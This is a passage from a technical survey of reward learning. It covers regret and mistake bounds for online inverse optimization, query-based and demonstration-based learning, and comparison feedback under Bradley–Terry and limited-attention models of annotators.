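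In d dimensions they get S ≤ 24d². The best step size is then of order 1/d, and the regret is of order d.

*Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) reached √d later the same month, but with a randomised learner whose running time has no polynomial bound. The constant in the theorem is 2²¹, or about two million, which Sakaue did not try to reduce. With that constant, the guarantee is smaller than the variable metric's only when d is above ten billion, so the result is important because it shows that √d is possible.

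### Taking back a stretch

In *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026) get regret of order √d with a practical constant by changing one thing in the variable-metric method. Each correction stretches the metric along v, which shortens later steps in that direction. In the earlier method, a stretch is permanent. It also magnifies any remaining error along v, so the proof has to keep every stretch small, with a weight of order 1/d, to control that error. With such small stretches, S can be as large as d², which leads to regret of order d.

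Simply making the stretches heavier doesn't work, because the learner can become confident about a direction while its estimate is still far off in that direction. In an example by Gupta and colleagues, w* is at distance 1 from the starting estimate and every correction points straight at it. With heavy permanent stretches, each step is 8/9 as long as the one before, and the steps add up to a distance of only 3/√d. With 100 dimensions, the estimate stops after moving 0.3, and the learner loses at least 0.7 in every round.

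The solution is to make heavy stretches removable. Each stretch comes with a slab, a band around the estimate at the time the stretch is made. If further corrections push the estimate out of the slab, the learner removes the stretch at the moment of crossing, even mid-step, and continues along a new path. A direction that keeps producing corrections therefore never builds up much resistance.

In the proof, making a stretch adds a penalty to the measured distance between p and w*, and revoking it gives a refund. Both contain the square of the loss r in the round when the learner made the stretch, and the squares cancel. What remains is at most αr, half of the progress 2αr from that round's step. The width of the slab is chosen so that the refund also covers the cost of the step itself. Only the stretches that are never revoked still have to be paid for, and their squared step lengths sum to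 at most 9d, where the earlier proof had 24d². The best step size rises to order 1/√d, and the regret comes out as

regret ≤ 12.75 · √d

for every T. The method is deterministic, and its running time is polynomial in d and T. Whether √d is possible with an amount of work per round that doesn't depend on T is still open.

AI systems did much of the mathematics behind these last three results. Cai and colleagues report that a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro found their main proof from a single prompt. Sakaue worked out the main result in long discussions with GPT-6 Astra. A system built on Gemini 4 produced the October proof, and the proof checker Lean has verified it.

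### Random signs, and a warning about units

No learner can improve on √d by more than a constant factor. In the argument, which Sakaue adapts from the 2025 paper, a separate coin toss decides whether each component of w* is 1/√d or −1/√d. In round i the learner must choose between +1 and −1 along coordinate i. It cannot infer the sign of that component from earlier rounds, so the learner's expected value is 0 while the expert gets 1/√d. The expected loss over d rounds is therefore √d. With 100 dimensions, every learner loses at least 10 on average against some choice of w*, and the revocable metric loses at most 127.5.

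Cai and colleagues observe that telling the learner the size of its loss after each round wouldn't reduce this lower bound. The learner incurs this loss because it has to commit before each coin is revealed, and the feedback arrives only after that.

The 2017 results use a different scale from these. Amin and colleagues allow each component of θ to be anywhere between −1 and 1, so the vector can have length √d, while the 2026 papers cap its length at 1. With 100 unknown rewards, the maximum lengths differ by a factor of 10. The 2025 paper by Sakaue and colleagues gives a lower bound of order d, but its options can have lengths that grow with √d. On the common scale, that lower bound is of order √d, which is consistent with an upper bound of order √d.

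In the 2017 units, the October guarantee becomes a total shortfall of at most 12.75d. Known task rewards don't affect this bound, because they cancel as in the ellipsoid proof. Each mistake adds more than ε to the shortfall, so there can be at most 12.75d/ε mistakes. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1 that is 1,275, which is worse than the ellipsoid's 1,065 and far worse than the 80 for centroid cuts. The best known algorithm for regret therefore doesn't give the best guarantee on mistakes. If an expert has to stop and correct each mistake, the centroid method is the better choice. If the expert's choices are visible anyway and small losses add up, as they do for the navigation service, it is better to control regret.

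Neither low regret nor a small number of mistakes identifies the reward. Dewasurendra's and Sakaue's learners don't form an estimate of the weights before they see the options, and need not recommend what any single estimate would favour. The October method keeps an estimate, but the theorem by Gupta and colleagues only guarantees that it stays within 1.46 of w*, which is a looser bound than the distance of 1 it starts within.

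## How the count grows with the number of candidate rewards

The mistake bounds in the previous section grow with d, the number of unknown rewards, because the learner starts with almost no knowledge of them. A learner may instead have a list of N candidate reward functions, one of which is correct. The counting argument then gives a minimum of log₂ N yes/no questions. Whether the learner can get close to that minimum depends on which questions it can ask.

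### Halving the list or crossing off one candidate

Suppose each of ten squares is worth either 0 or 1, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidate rewards. Each question about a new square halves the number of candidates, whatever the answer, so ten questions identify the reward.

Now suppose there are 1,024 squares, and exactly one is worth 1 while the rest are worth nothing. There are also 1,024 candidate rewards here, one for each square. But if the learner can only ask "Is it this square?", each "no" rules out one candidate, so the search takes 1,023 questions in the worst case.

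The learner could solve this problem by offering the person two actions, one leading to a random square in the left half of the grid and the other to a random square in the right half. Each choice halves the list of candidate rewards, so ten choices are enough. However, the two actions differ in value by only 1/512 in the first round, and a real person might not notice the difference.

Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) study this contrast in general in *PAC Learning with Query Feedback*. Their learner has to label examples, and for each one it may ask whether the true label belongs to some set. They assign every list of possible labels a value that depends on which sets the learner can ask about. For 1,024 labels, the value is 1,023 if each question tests one label and 10 if the learner can ask about any set. Adding these values over examples that the learner must resolve separately gives the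 query dimension D. To reach error rate ε, a learner needs at least on the order of D/ε examples. About D²/ε are always enough, up to logarithmic factors, and about D/ε are enough when the questions can always split a list into parts of similar size.

### When generalised binary search works

Generalised binary search chooses the available question that splits the remaining candidates most evenly. Melo and Lopes adapted it to IRL, where each candidate reward determines the best action in every state. The learner gives each candidate a weight and, in each state, totals the weights of the candidates that favour each action. It usually asks the expert about the state where the highest total is smallest. It then raises the weights of the candidates whose best action matches the expert's answer and lowers the others.

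Two conditions, which Nowak introduced for yes/no questions, guarantee that good questions exist. The first is that the questions form a connected network in which at most k candidates predict different answers to neighbouring questions. The second is that, for some mixture of questions, every candidate predicts a reasonable balance of "yes" and "no" answers. A number c between 0 and 1 measures the imbalance for the most one-sided candidate.

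The conditions work together. If no question divides the candidates well, the second condition ensures that most candidates predict "yes" to some question and "no" to another. Along a path between those two questions, at most k predictions change at each step. The majority therefore can't flip from "yes" to "no" without passing through a nearly even split, unless the list is already short. Nowak's bound on the number of questions is

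log N / log(1/λ), with λ = max{(1 + c)/2, (k + 1)/(k + 2)},

rounded up. It gives very different results for three lists of 1,024 candidates.

| Candidates and questions | c | λ | Bound | Questions needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values of one reward, tested with thresholds | 0 | 0.667 | 18 | 10 |
| One rewarding square among 1,024, tested one at a time | 0.998 | 0.999 | 7,095 | 1,023 |
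| Ten squares worth 0 or 1, tested one at a time | 1 | 1 | None | 10 |

In the second row, every candidate predicts "no" to nearly every question, so c is almost 1. In the third row, the candidate in which every square is worth 1 predicts "yes" to every question. The theorem then gives no bound, although halving works perfectly, so its conditions are sufficient but not necessary. *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* (2018) adds examples in which k is at least of order √N. With k = 32 and 1,024 candidates, the bound would be about 230 questions.

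Melo and Lopes prove a similar result for experts who choose among several actions and sometimes err. If k = 1, the chance of settling on the wrong candidate after t questions is at most N(1 − λ′)^t, where λ′ is at most 1/4 and shrinks as the expert becomes less reliable. In the best case, λ′ = 1/4, being 99% sure takes about 40 questions for 1,024 candidates and about 64 for a million.

Choosing questions carefully reduces the count only if the learner has excluded enough rewards in advance for an answer in one state to rule out actions in others. A grid with 100 squares and five actions has 5¹⁰⁰ policies, and each is the best policy for some reward function. If the list of candidates includes a reward for every policy, an answer about one square gives no information about the others, so the learner has to ask about all 100 however carefully it chooses its questions. That count is still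 logarithmic in the length of the list.

### A lower bound for separated candidates

Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also find a lower bound that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but they count observed transitions, which are single steps from one state to the next. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as the first lower bound for IRL.

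The proof uses a finite list of problems with n states and two actions. Each problem pairs a reward function with its own transition probabilities, and the expert takes action 1 in every state. The problems are β-separated, meaning that action 1 beats action 2 by at least β in every state when the absolute values of the rewards add up to 1. The reward from one problem would not make action 1 optimal in any of the others, so the learner has to work out which problem it faces.

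Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how well it can do. If N problems are equally likely and the data carry an amount of information I about the right one, the learner errs with probability at least

1 − (I + log 2)/log N.

To be right more than half the time, the learner needs I to exceed ½ log N − log 2. Komanduru and Honorio make the transition probabilities so similar across problems that each transition carries very little information. With a list of n problems, the learner needs on the order of n log n transitions. According to their formula, the learner still errs at least half the time after 47 transitions in a 100-state problem, or after about 800 transitions in a 1,000-state problem.

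When the separation β is smaller, the bound is of order log n/(n²β²), so halving β quadruples it. Their earlier paper, *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), gives an upper bound that also contains 1/β² and a logarithm but grows with the number of states.

The lower bound depends on the learner not knowing the dynamics. The expert takes the same action in every problem on the list, so its choices don't help distinguish the problems. A learner that already knew the transition probabilities could pick the right reward without any data. The n log n transitions are therefore needed only to learn the dynamics, and the bound doesn't apply to the settings covered so far, in which the learner knows them.

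### Learning without hearing about mistakes

A learner may see good choices without being told whether its own were good, like the navigation service in the previous section. For example, someone training an assistant to answer emails might show it one good reply to each message without checking the assistant's own replies.

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study this situation in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*. In each round the learner receives a question, answers it, and then sees one correct answer. A candidate reward specifies which answers are correct, and one question may have millions of correct answers. The paper's motivating example is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a language model on good answers written by experts.

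A learner that adopts an arbitrary candidate that fits the demonstrations can fail completely. Suppose there are only two candidates. Under the first, only the formal reply is correct, and under the second, formal and casual replies are both correct. If the first is true, every demonstration is formal, so both candidates fit however many demonstrations the learner sees. A learner that adopts the second may then send casual replies forever. A learner that always sends the formal reply makes no mistakes, because that reply is correct under both candidates, but it never finds out which one is true.

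The rule this suggests, giving the answer that is correct under the most remaining candidates, can be very slow. Suppose there are 1,024 candidates, and each question has two possible answers, A and B. A is correct under every remaining candidate except the true one. B is correct under every remaining candidate except two false ones, a different two each time. In the first round the learner chooses A, by 1,023 candidates to 1,022. This is a mistake, and the demonstration of B eliminates only two candidates. The same thing happens in every later round until only one false candidate is left, so the learner makes 511 mistakes in all.

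Joshi and colleagues fix this with weights. Every candidate starts with weight 1, and the learner gives the answer with the largest total weight behind it. After each demonstration, it

- removes every candidate under which the demonstrated answer is wrong,
- doubles the weight of every candidate under which the demonstrated answer is correct but the learner's own answer is wrong, and
- leaves the other weights alone.

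In the example, the true candidate's weight doubles with each mistake. After two mistakes it has weight 4, B leads 1,021 to 1,019, and the learner makes no more mistakes.

In general, this learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes, or ten for 1,024 candidates. To prove it, let P be the total weight of the candidates under which only the demonstrated answer is correct, and Q the total weight of those under which only the learner's answer is correct. Candidates under which both are correct support both answers equally, and the learner chose the answer with the most support, so Q ≥ P. The update adds P to the total weight and removes at least Q, so the total never rises above its starting value of N. The update never removes the true candidate, because every demonstration is correct, and the true candidate's weight doubles with each mistake. After M mistakes its weight is at least 2^M, which can't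 exceed N, so M ≤ log₂ N.

The learner doubles weights without information on whether it has made a mistake, so neither it nor the person can determine how many of the ten mistakes remain.

No learner can guarantee fewer mistakes on every list of this size. For every N, Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, construct a list of N candidates that forces log₂ N mistakes, rounded down. Their construction is for a special case in which the learner has to keep producing new valid examples from an unknown language. A learner can guarantee fewer mistakes if it may offer several answers and only one has to be correct. With k answers per question, Joshi and colleagues get a bound of log N / log(k + 1), so a learner that offers three answers makes at most five mistakes on 1,024 candidates.

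A limit on mistakes can be turned into a number of demonstrations if the questions are random draws from a fixed distribution. With probability 1 − δ, the error rate after m demonstrations is at most

(16 ln N + 12 ln(2/δ))/m.

For an error rate of 1% with 99% confidence, 1,024 candidate rewards require about 17,400 demonstrations and a million require about 28,500, so a list about a thousand times longer needs less than two-thirds more demonstrations. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) proves that some dependence on both log N and log(1/δ) is unavoidable.

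### Starting with a prior

The learner can give candidates different starting weights. If the true reward starts with a share p of the total weight, the same proof shows that the learner makes at most log₂(1/p) mistakes. With 1,024 equally weighted candidates, p is 1/1,024 and the limit is ten. The limit would be three if the true reward started with a share of 1/8, and 19 if it started with a share of one in a million. A candidate with no starting weight can never gain any, so a learner should leave out only rewards it is certain are wrong.

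A prior also lets the learner handle an infinite list of candidates. Kleinberg and colleagues give the i-th candidate a weight of 1/i² and let the learner consider twice as many candidates in each round as in the round before. If the i-th candidate is the true one, the learner makes at most 3 log₂ i + 0.7 mistakes. This means at most 30 mistakes if the true candidate is the thousandth on the list, and at most 60 if it is the millionth.

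The mistakes may come late, however. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an infinite list of candidates. Any learner that stops making mistakes on this list as early as the best known methods do must make about i mistakes on the i-th candidate. So someone who wants an assistant to become reliable by a certain date may have to accept more mistakes in total.

### From lists to continuous rewards

If a reward can take any value between 0 and 1, no prior can give every value a positive weight. The usual remedy is to replace the continuous class with a list of candidates that has at least one within ε of every reward in the class. The covering number N(ε) is the length of the shortest such list. For one reward between 0 and 1, the five values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are enough at ε = 0.1. For d such rewards, the list has 5^d members, so the logarithm of its length is proportional to d.

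A learner with a single list of accuracy ε can keep its loss to at most 2ε in all but at most log₂ N(ε) rounds, but these smaller losses can add up to 2εT over T rounds. A finer list reduces that sum but has more members, and even with the best choice of ε, the bound on total loss still grows like d log T.

*Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) removes the dependence on T by using lists of every accuracy at once. An answer's loss is how much worse it is than the best available answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two candidates are within ε of each other if the losses they assign never differ by more than ε. Differences that never affect a decision therefore don't lengthen the lists.

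For each positive integer j, the learner takes a list of accuracy 2^(−j−1). Each candidate on that list becomes a tolerant test, which an answer passes if the candidate assigns it a loss of at most 2^(−j−1). The tests at level j share a total starting weight of 2^(−j), so the starting weights add up to 1. The learner gives the answer that passes the tests with the largest total weight. After the demonstration, it removes every test that the demonstrated answer fails and doubles the weight of every test that the demonstrated answer passes but the learner's own answer fails.

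The guarantee rests on two short lemmas.

**The total weight never rises.** The learner chooses its answer and updates the weights as it does with a finite list, so the earlier proof still holds with tests in place of candidates.

**At every level j, one test is never removed, and its weight doubles whenever the learner's loss exceeds 2^(−j).** This test is based on a candidate within 2^(−j−1) of the true reward. The demonstrated answer has a true loss of 0, so its loss under the candidate is at most 2^(−j−1), and it passes the test. If the learner's answer also passes, its true loss is at most 2^(−j−1) + 2^(−j−1) = 2^(−j). An answer with a larger loss must therefore fail, and the test's weight doubles.

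The surviving test at level j starts with a weight of 2^(−j)/N(2^(−j−1)), and its weight can never exceed 1. The number of rounds with a loss above 2^(−j) is therefore at most

log₂ N(2^(−j−1)) + j.

All the levels have to share one vote. Separate votes could favour different answers, and the learner can give only one.

For a class with ten parameters and a covering number of (3/ε)¹⁰, the limits are:

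| Loss above | Maximum number of rounds |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 36 |
| 1/4 | 47 |
| 1/8 | 58 |
| 1/16 | 69 |

Each time the tolerance halves, the limit rises by only 11 rounds. The total loss therefore converges, and in this example it stays below 48 no matter how long the learner works. In general, if the covering number is (A/ε)^d, the total loss is at most d(log₂ A + 3) + 2.

Dewasurendra tested the method against an opponent that chose each question to cause the largest loss it could find. Over 512 rounds, the learner's total loss averaged 2.1. A learner with a single list lost 88.9 at an accuracy of 1/4 and 21.3 at an accuracy of 1/32.

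### Linear, low-rank and neural-network rewards

Applying the theorem to a class of rewards requires only the class's covering number. The table gives the resulting limits on total loss, in units of the largest possible loss in a single round.

| Reward class | Limit on total loss |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum of 100 features | 461 |
| 1,000-by-1,000 matrix of rank 5 | About 62,000 |
| 1,000-by-1,000 matrix of any rank | About 4.6 million |
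| Neural network with a billion weights | More than 3 billion |

For weighted sums, the later methods in the previous section do better, at order √d. The matrix rewards describe how well each of 1,000 features of a person matches each of 1,000 features of an item, so an unrestricted matrix has a million unknown numbers. A matrix of rank 5 is the sum of five patterns, each made from one list of 1,000 numbers for people and one for items. That leaves about 10,000 unknowns and lowers the limit by a factor of about 75.

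The network result covers ReLU networks, a common design in which each unit passes on its input if it is positive and outputs 0 otherwise. For a network with p weights and L layers, the limit is

p · [log₂(1 + 4BRS^(L−1)√L/G) + 3] + 2.

Here B limits the overall size of the weights, R limits the size of the input, S is the most that any layer can stretch its input, and G is the largest possible loss. The logarithm is always positive, so a billion weights give a limit of more than three billion units. That limit can be much higher, since the factor S^(L−1) can add about 49 billion if each of 50 layers can double its input. If each of the billion weights is stored as a 32-bit number, the finite-list theorem of Joshi and colleagues gives a limit of 32 billion mistakes.

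Dewasurendra also converts total loss into a number of demonstrations on random questions. For an average loss of 1% of the maximum, the network guarantee requires more than 470 billion demonstrations.

These are upper bounds, so a learner may need far fewer demonstrations. The proof counts settings of the weights, but very different settings can produce nearly the same reward function. It also covers the worst possible sequence of questions. Dewasurendra proves a lower bound of d/2 on the total loss, but for a class in which each parameter matters for only one question, so the learner has to guess each parameter separately. A network's weights don't work like that, so the lower bound doesn't apply to them.

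A good prior could greatly reduce the limit. The proof still works if the tests at each level start with unequal weights, with log₂(1/starting weight) replacing the logarithm of the covering number. If earlier training justified a starting weight of 2^(−1000) for a test close to the true reward, the learner would lose more than that test's tolerance in at most 1,000 rounds. Joshi and colleagues leave open how to turn the knowledge in a pretrained language model into a suitable class of rewards.

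### The cost of computing the vote

All these voting methods have to keep track of every candidate. That is easy for a million candidates, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With ten parameters and 1,000 rounds, the finest list in Dewasurendra's method can have about 10³⁸ members. Generalised binary search has a similar problem, because each greedy step takes time proportional to the number of candidates multiplied by the number of distinct questions. Melo and Lopes avoid this by using a random sample of rewards, so the true reward may not be among the candidates.

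With a single unknown parameter, the number of tests grows only in proportion to the number of rounds. Dewasurendra used ratings by ten users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, to test a version that tolerates imperfect demonstrations. The only unknown was the direction of each user's taste in a plane, so 4,810 tests per user were enough, and the whole experiment took 1.6 seconds of processor time. Over 256 choices, the total loss averaged 3.5, compared with 7.7 for a method that keeps a single estimate of the direction. A model fitted to the same ratings defined the users' true tastes, so the experiment tests the algorithm but not how well it would predict what people like.

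Fast methods also exist for some classes with many parameters. *Polynomial-Time Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) gives them for certain families of logical rules, such as lists of conditions that must all hold. Nobody has found a fast method for neural-network rewards.

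## When the feedback is comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score each one or demonstrate the right behaviour. Developers of language models rely on this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward function to those choices and train the model to produce answers with a high reward. The number of comparisons needed depends mainly on how close the options are in value and whether the annotators notice the differences.

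### At most one bit per comparison

A comparison without ties has two possible answers, so identifying one of N candidate rewards takes at least log₂ N comparisons. For a continuous reward class, the covering number N(ε) replaces N. Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis (1990) prove in *Active Learning Using Arbitrary Binary Valued Queries* that if the learner may ask any yes/no question, log₂ N(ε) questions, rounded up, are necessary and sufficient for an accuracy of ε. They also find that allowing some chance of failure reduces this number very little.

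Identifying a linear reward with d unknown weights between −1 and 1 to accuracy ε takes at least about d log₂(1/ε) comparisons, the same minimum as for separate state rewards. Ten weights at an accuracy of 0.01 therefore take at least 67 comparisons.

A full demonstration can give much more information than a comparison. In the bonus method, seven demonstrations provide information that would take at least 658 comparisons to get. A single choice among 1,024 routes can give as much information as ten comparisons, but it gives less if the learner could have predicted it.

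Ranking several options at once can also get more information from each question. Five answers have 120 possible orders, so a full ranking gives up to 6.9 bits, while naming the best of the five gives at most 2.3. But rankings take more effort, so *Beyond Labels* (2026) recommends the query with the most expected bits per unit of effort. If ranking five answers took ten times as long as comparing two, well-chosen comparisons would give more information in the same time.

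The minimum number of questions assumes that each one halves the list of candidates. *Active classification with comparison queries* cautions that such questions are little use in practice if a human annotator can't answer them. A learner limited to comparisons has to look for pairs whose comparison comes close to halving the list.

### Pairs that cut the range and pairs that don't

Suppose a person judges hotels by two features, quietness and centrality, each scored from 0 to 10. The reward is w × quietness + (1 − w) × centrality, and the learner knows only that w is between 0 and 1. If hotel A is quieter by a points and hotel B is more central by b points, the person prefers A when w·a is greater than (1 − w)·b, or equivalently when w is greater than b/(a + b). If one hotel is better on both features, the person prefers it whatever w is, so the learner gains no information about w from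 the answer.

For a person with w = 0.6, a learner that chooses its pairs well can halve the range with each answer. The last column shows how many random pairs would still narrow the range after each answer, if all scores are independent and equally likely.

| A is quieter by | B is more central by | Threshold for w | Choice | Remaining range | Random pairs that would still help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
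| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | A | 0.5 to 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 | B | 0.5 to 0.75 | 15% |
| 3 | 5 | 0.625 | B | 0.5 to 0.625 | 8% |
| 7 | 9 | 0.5625 | A | 0.5625 to 0.625 | 4% |

After seven halvings, only about one random pair in 200 would help.

*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) studies a person who ranks objects by their distance from an unknown ideal point in a space of features. If any order is possible, ranking 100 objects takes at least 525 comparisons. With two features, only about 12 million orders are possible, so the lower bound falls to 24.

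Their algorithm goes through the pairs and asks only about those whose order doesn't already follow from earlier answers. On average it needs at most a constant times d log n comparisons, and in simulations with 100 objects it never used more than twice the minimum. A learner that picked pairs at random would need about 3,500 of the 4,950 possible comparisons for an even chance of knowing the full order. But for some arrangements of the objects, even with two features, any learner needs at least n − 1 comparisons, however it chooses its pairs.

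### Why small gaps take so many answers

The pairs that best divide the range are hard for a person to judge because the two options are nearly equal in value. In the third hotel comparison, the quieter hotel's advantage is worth 1.8 and the more central one's is worth 2.0, so a real person might choose either.

The usual description of such noise is the Bradley–Terry model, in which

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

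where r is the reward. Equal rewards give a 50–50 split, and a gap of 2 gives 88% for the better option. This is the same formula as for the expert who chooses with some randomness, applied to a single choice with λ = 1.

Suppose the learner wants to know whether the gap between A and B is +g or −g. For small g, the probability of choosing A is about ½ + g/4 in the first case and ½ − g/4 in the second. After n independent answers, the share that favour A has a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n). For the majority to be right 95% of the time, g/4 must be at least 1.64 standard deviations, which gives

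n ≈ 10.8/g².

Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of answers needed. The lower bound in the table comes from a theorem in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) and holds for any method with at most a 5% chance of error.

| Gap g | Chance that one answer is right | Minimum for any method | Enough for a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 14 | About 43 |
| 0.05 | 51% | 1,297 | About 4,300 |

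In the hotel example, the four comparisons have gaps of 0.4, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.6. Making each majority 95% reliable would take about 400 answers instead of four, and the third comparison would use 270 of them.

A learner can sometimes get by with fewer answers by making the two options differ more. If hotel A is quieter by ten points and hotel B is more central by ten points, the threshold is still 0.5, but the gap is 2 instead of 0.4. Three answers are then enough, compared with 67 for the first pair in the table.

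Real options can't always be stretched like this, so the learner has to choose among the pairs it has. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) study a linear Bradley–Terry reward and a fixed list of pairs, where the learner must predict the better option in every pair. Since the reward gaps all depend on the same weights, the learner can use an answer about one pair to help estimate the gaps in others. After t answers, the uncertainty about a pair's gap is about u/√t, where u depends on which pairs the learner has asked about. The prediction is safe once this uncertainty is smaller than the size of the gap, g, so the learner needs on the order of (u/g)² answers for the pair with the largest u/g.

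Standard methods reduce only u, the uncertainty in the estimated gap g between two options, so they may keep querying a pair with a gap of 3 ± 2 even though its sign is already clear. Zhao and Jun's method reduces u/g, so it concentrates on pairs whose sign is still unclear, such as one with a gap of 0.1 ± 0.3. They prove that the leading term in the number of comparisons their method needs is within a constant factor of the best possible, where the constant depends on the largest gap.

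*Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) gives a lower bound on the number of judgments needed to rank options when the judge only picks a winner from several. The bound still grows as 1/ε², and it is inversely proportional to the least popular option's chance of winning, because the judge's choices provide little information about an option's place among the losers if it almost never wins.

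All these counts assume that repeating a question gives an independent answer, but one person may give the same wrong answer every time. Jamieson and Nowak point out that no method can then guarantee the exact ranking, because two rankings that differ in a single pair may be impossible to tell apart. To order a pair, they instead compare both objects with others that may lie between them and decide by majority vote. On human judgements of how similar 100 sounds were, their method used about 15% of the comparisons in a two-feature model and disagreed with 31% of the judgements, compared with 23% for a model that used all the comparisons.

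### Differences that the judge misses

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 50–50 split between two options means they are equally good. Xing's paper is about another possible explanation, that one option is much better in a way annotators don't notice. For instance, two pieces of code may look equally good to a hurried reviewer even though one has a serious security flaw.

Xing describes such choices by their log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing A. In the Bradley–Terry model the log odds equal the reward gap. In Xing's model they equal

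η + βΔ,

where Δ is the gap that the annotator would see after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier β measures how much of that gap gets through to the answer, and η is a default pull towards, say, the longer answer or the one shown first. The idea comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people spend effort on information only when it seems worth the cost. Xing uses it to motivate the formula but doesn't derive the formula from it.

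If there is no default pull and the learner knows β, telling Δ = +g from Δ = −g with an error rate of at most α takes at least

4(1 − 2α)² / (β²g²)

answers. A gap of 2 with an attention multiplier of 0.025 is therefore as hard to detect as a gap of 0.05 with full attention, and takes at least 1,297 answers. If β is zero, no number of answers is enough.

Xing extends this to M equally likely candidate rewards and a learner that chooses each question in the light of earlier answers. The probability of picking the wrong candidate is at least

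1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ + log 2) / log M,

where dₜ limits how strongly answer t can distinguish any two candidates. If every candidate puts every gap between −1 and 1, dₜ is about β²/2 at most for small β. With 1,024 candidates, being right half the time then takes at least 555 answers when β is 0.1 and about 55,000 when β is 0.01. Without noise, ten well-chosen comparisons could identify the candidate with certainty.

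### Correct majorities, wrong ranking

Low attention that is the same for every pair only shrinks the estimated rewards. Attention that varies between pairs can change the order of those rewards. Xing shows this with three options, A, B and C, worth 2, 1 and 0. The log odds below are Xing's, with the free scale set to 0.1.

| Pair | True gap | Attention multiplier | Log odds | Share choosing the better option |
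|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| B and C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.2% |

The majority is right about every pair, but no set of rewards fits all three rows. The gap between A and C would have to be 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, and the log odds for that pair are only 0.1. With equal numbers of answers per pair and small log odds, a Bradley–Terry fit minimises the sum of squared errors, which puts A at 0.27, B at 0.33 and C at 0. The fit ranks B first because B beats C so clearly. More answers of the same kind only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong order.

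In this example the learner could detect the problem. If one reward function explains all the choices, the log odds around any loop, such as A to B to C and back to A, must add up to zero. Here they add up to 0.5. But rewards can pass this test and still be wrong. If annotators like concise answers for their own sake, the fitted reward can include conciseness without producing any inconsistency. Xing also proves that any reward function can explain any set of choice probabilities if the default pulls are free to vary, so comparisons alone can't separate reward from attention and defaults.

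Xing looked for such loops in real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two chatbots. Excluding ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Loops that no single score per model could explain made up 4.2% of the variation in log odds. In simulations, chance alone produced 2.5% on average, and it produced 4.2% or more less than once in a hundred runs.

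This is good evidence that one score per chatbot doesn't fully describe the votes, but weak evidence about attention. The votes combine many people and many prompts, which can create loops even if everyone pays full attention. The excess was largest for coding prompts, where answers are hard to check, but not by a statistically significant margin. There was no excess for mathematics. Counting ties as half-wins weakened the overall result. The misfit was small, since one score per chatbot accounted for nearly 96% of the variation.

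### Why better questions can't replace attention

Under Xing's model, one answer gives at most β²/4 units of information about the gap, measured by the same curvature as for experts who choose with some randomness. Choosing pairs well can bring the split close to 50–50, which maximises the rest of the formula but doesn't change the factor β².

Looking for close calls can even make matters worse, because the learner will select the two pieces of code, whose 50–50 split looks like a tiny gap in reward. It could use thousands of answers on that pair and conclude that security hardly matters to the annotators. A linear reward would then apply that conclusion to every other piece of code.

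Choosing a different pair helps only if the flaw is easier to see in that pair. Otherwise someone has to raise β directly, for example by giving reviewers more time or a tool that points out the flaw. Researchers in scalable oversight look for such methods to help people judge AI outputs that they would struggle to assess alone.

How long people take to answer may help distinguish a hidden gap from a small one. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. People's sensitivity to the same difference varied sixfold, which would mean a 36-fold difference in the number of answers needed. The task tested eyesight, not preferences, so nobody yet knows how well timing would work for comparing long answers.

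### Comparisons have to connect the options

Even attentive annotators leave the reward ambiguous if they compare the wrong pairs. Suppose they compare options 1, 2 and 3 with one another, and options 4, 5 and 6 with one another, but never across the two groups. Adding 10 to the reward of every option in the second group wouldn't change any of the predicted answers, so the learner can't tell which group is better.

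Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure this with a number called connectivity. Each pattern of errors in the estimated rewards has a ratio, which is the average squared error in the compared gaps divided by the variance of the errors across all options. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio. It is zero if errors can differ between options without affecting any compared gap, and the paper's bound on the squared error in the learned gaps is proportional to 1/connectivity. For six options with separate rewards, and with every compared pair used equally often, the definition gives the following values.

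| Pairs compared | Connectivity | Error bound relative to comparing all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of three, no link | 0 | Unlimited |
| Two groups of three, one link | 0.38 | 6.4 |
| A ring of six | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| All 15 pairs | 2.4 | 1 |

The choice of pairs also affects which reward function the learner recovers, even with unlimited data. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no available reward function fits the choices exactly, a Bradley–Terry fit converges to the closest one, where closeness gives more weight to pairs that annotators compare more often. Two teams could therefore ask the same people about the same options and learn different rewards because they compared some pairs more often than others.

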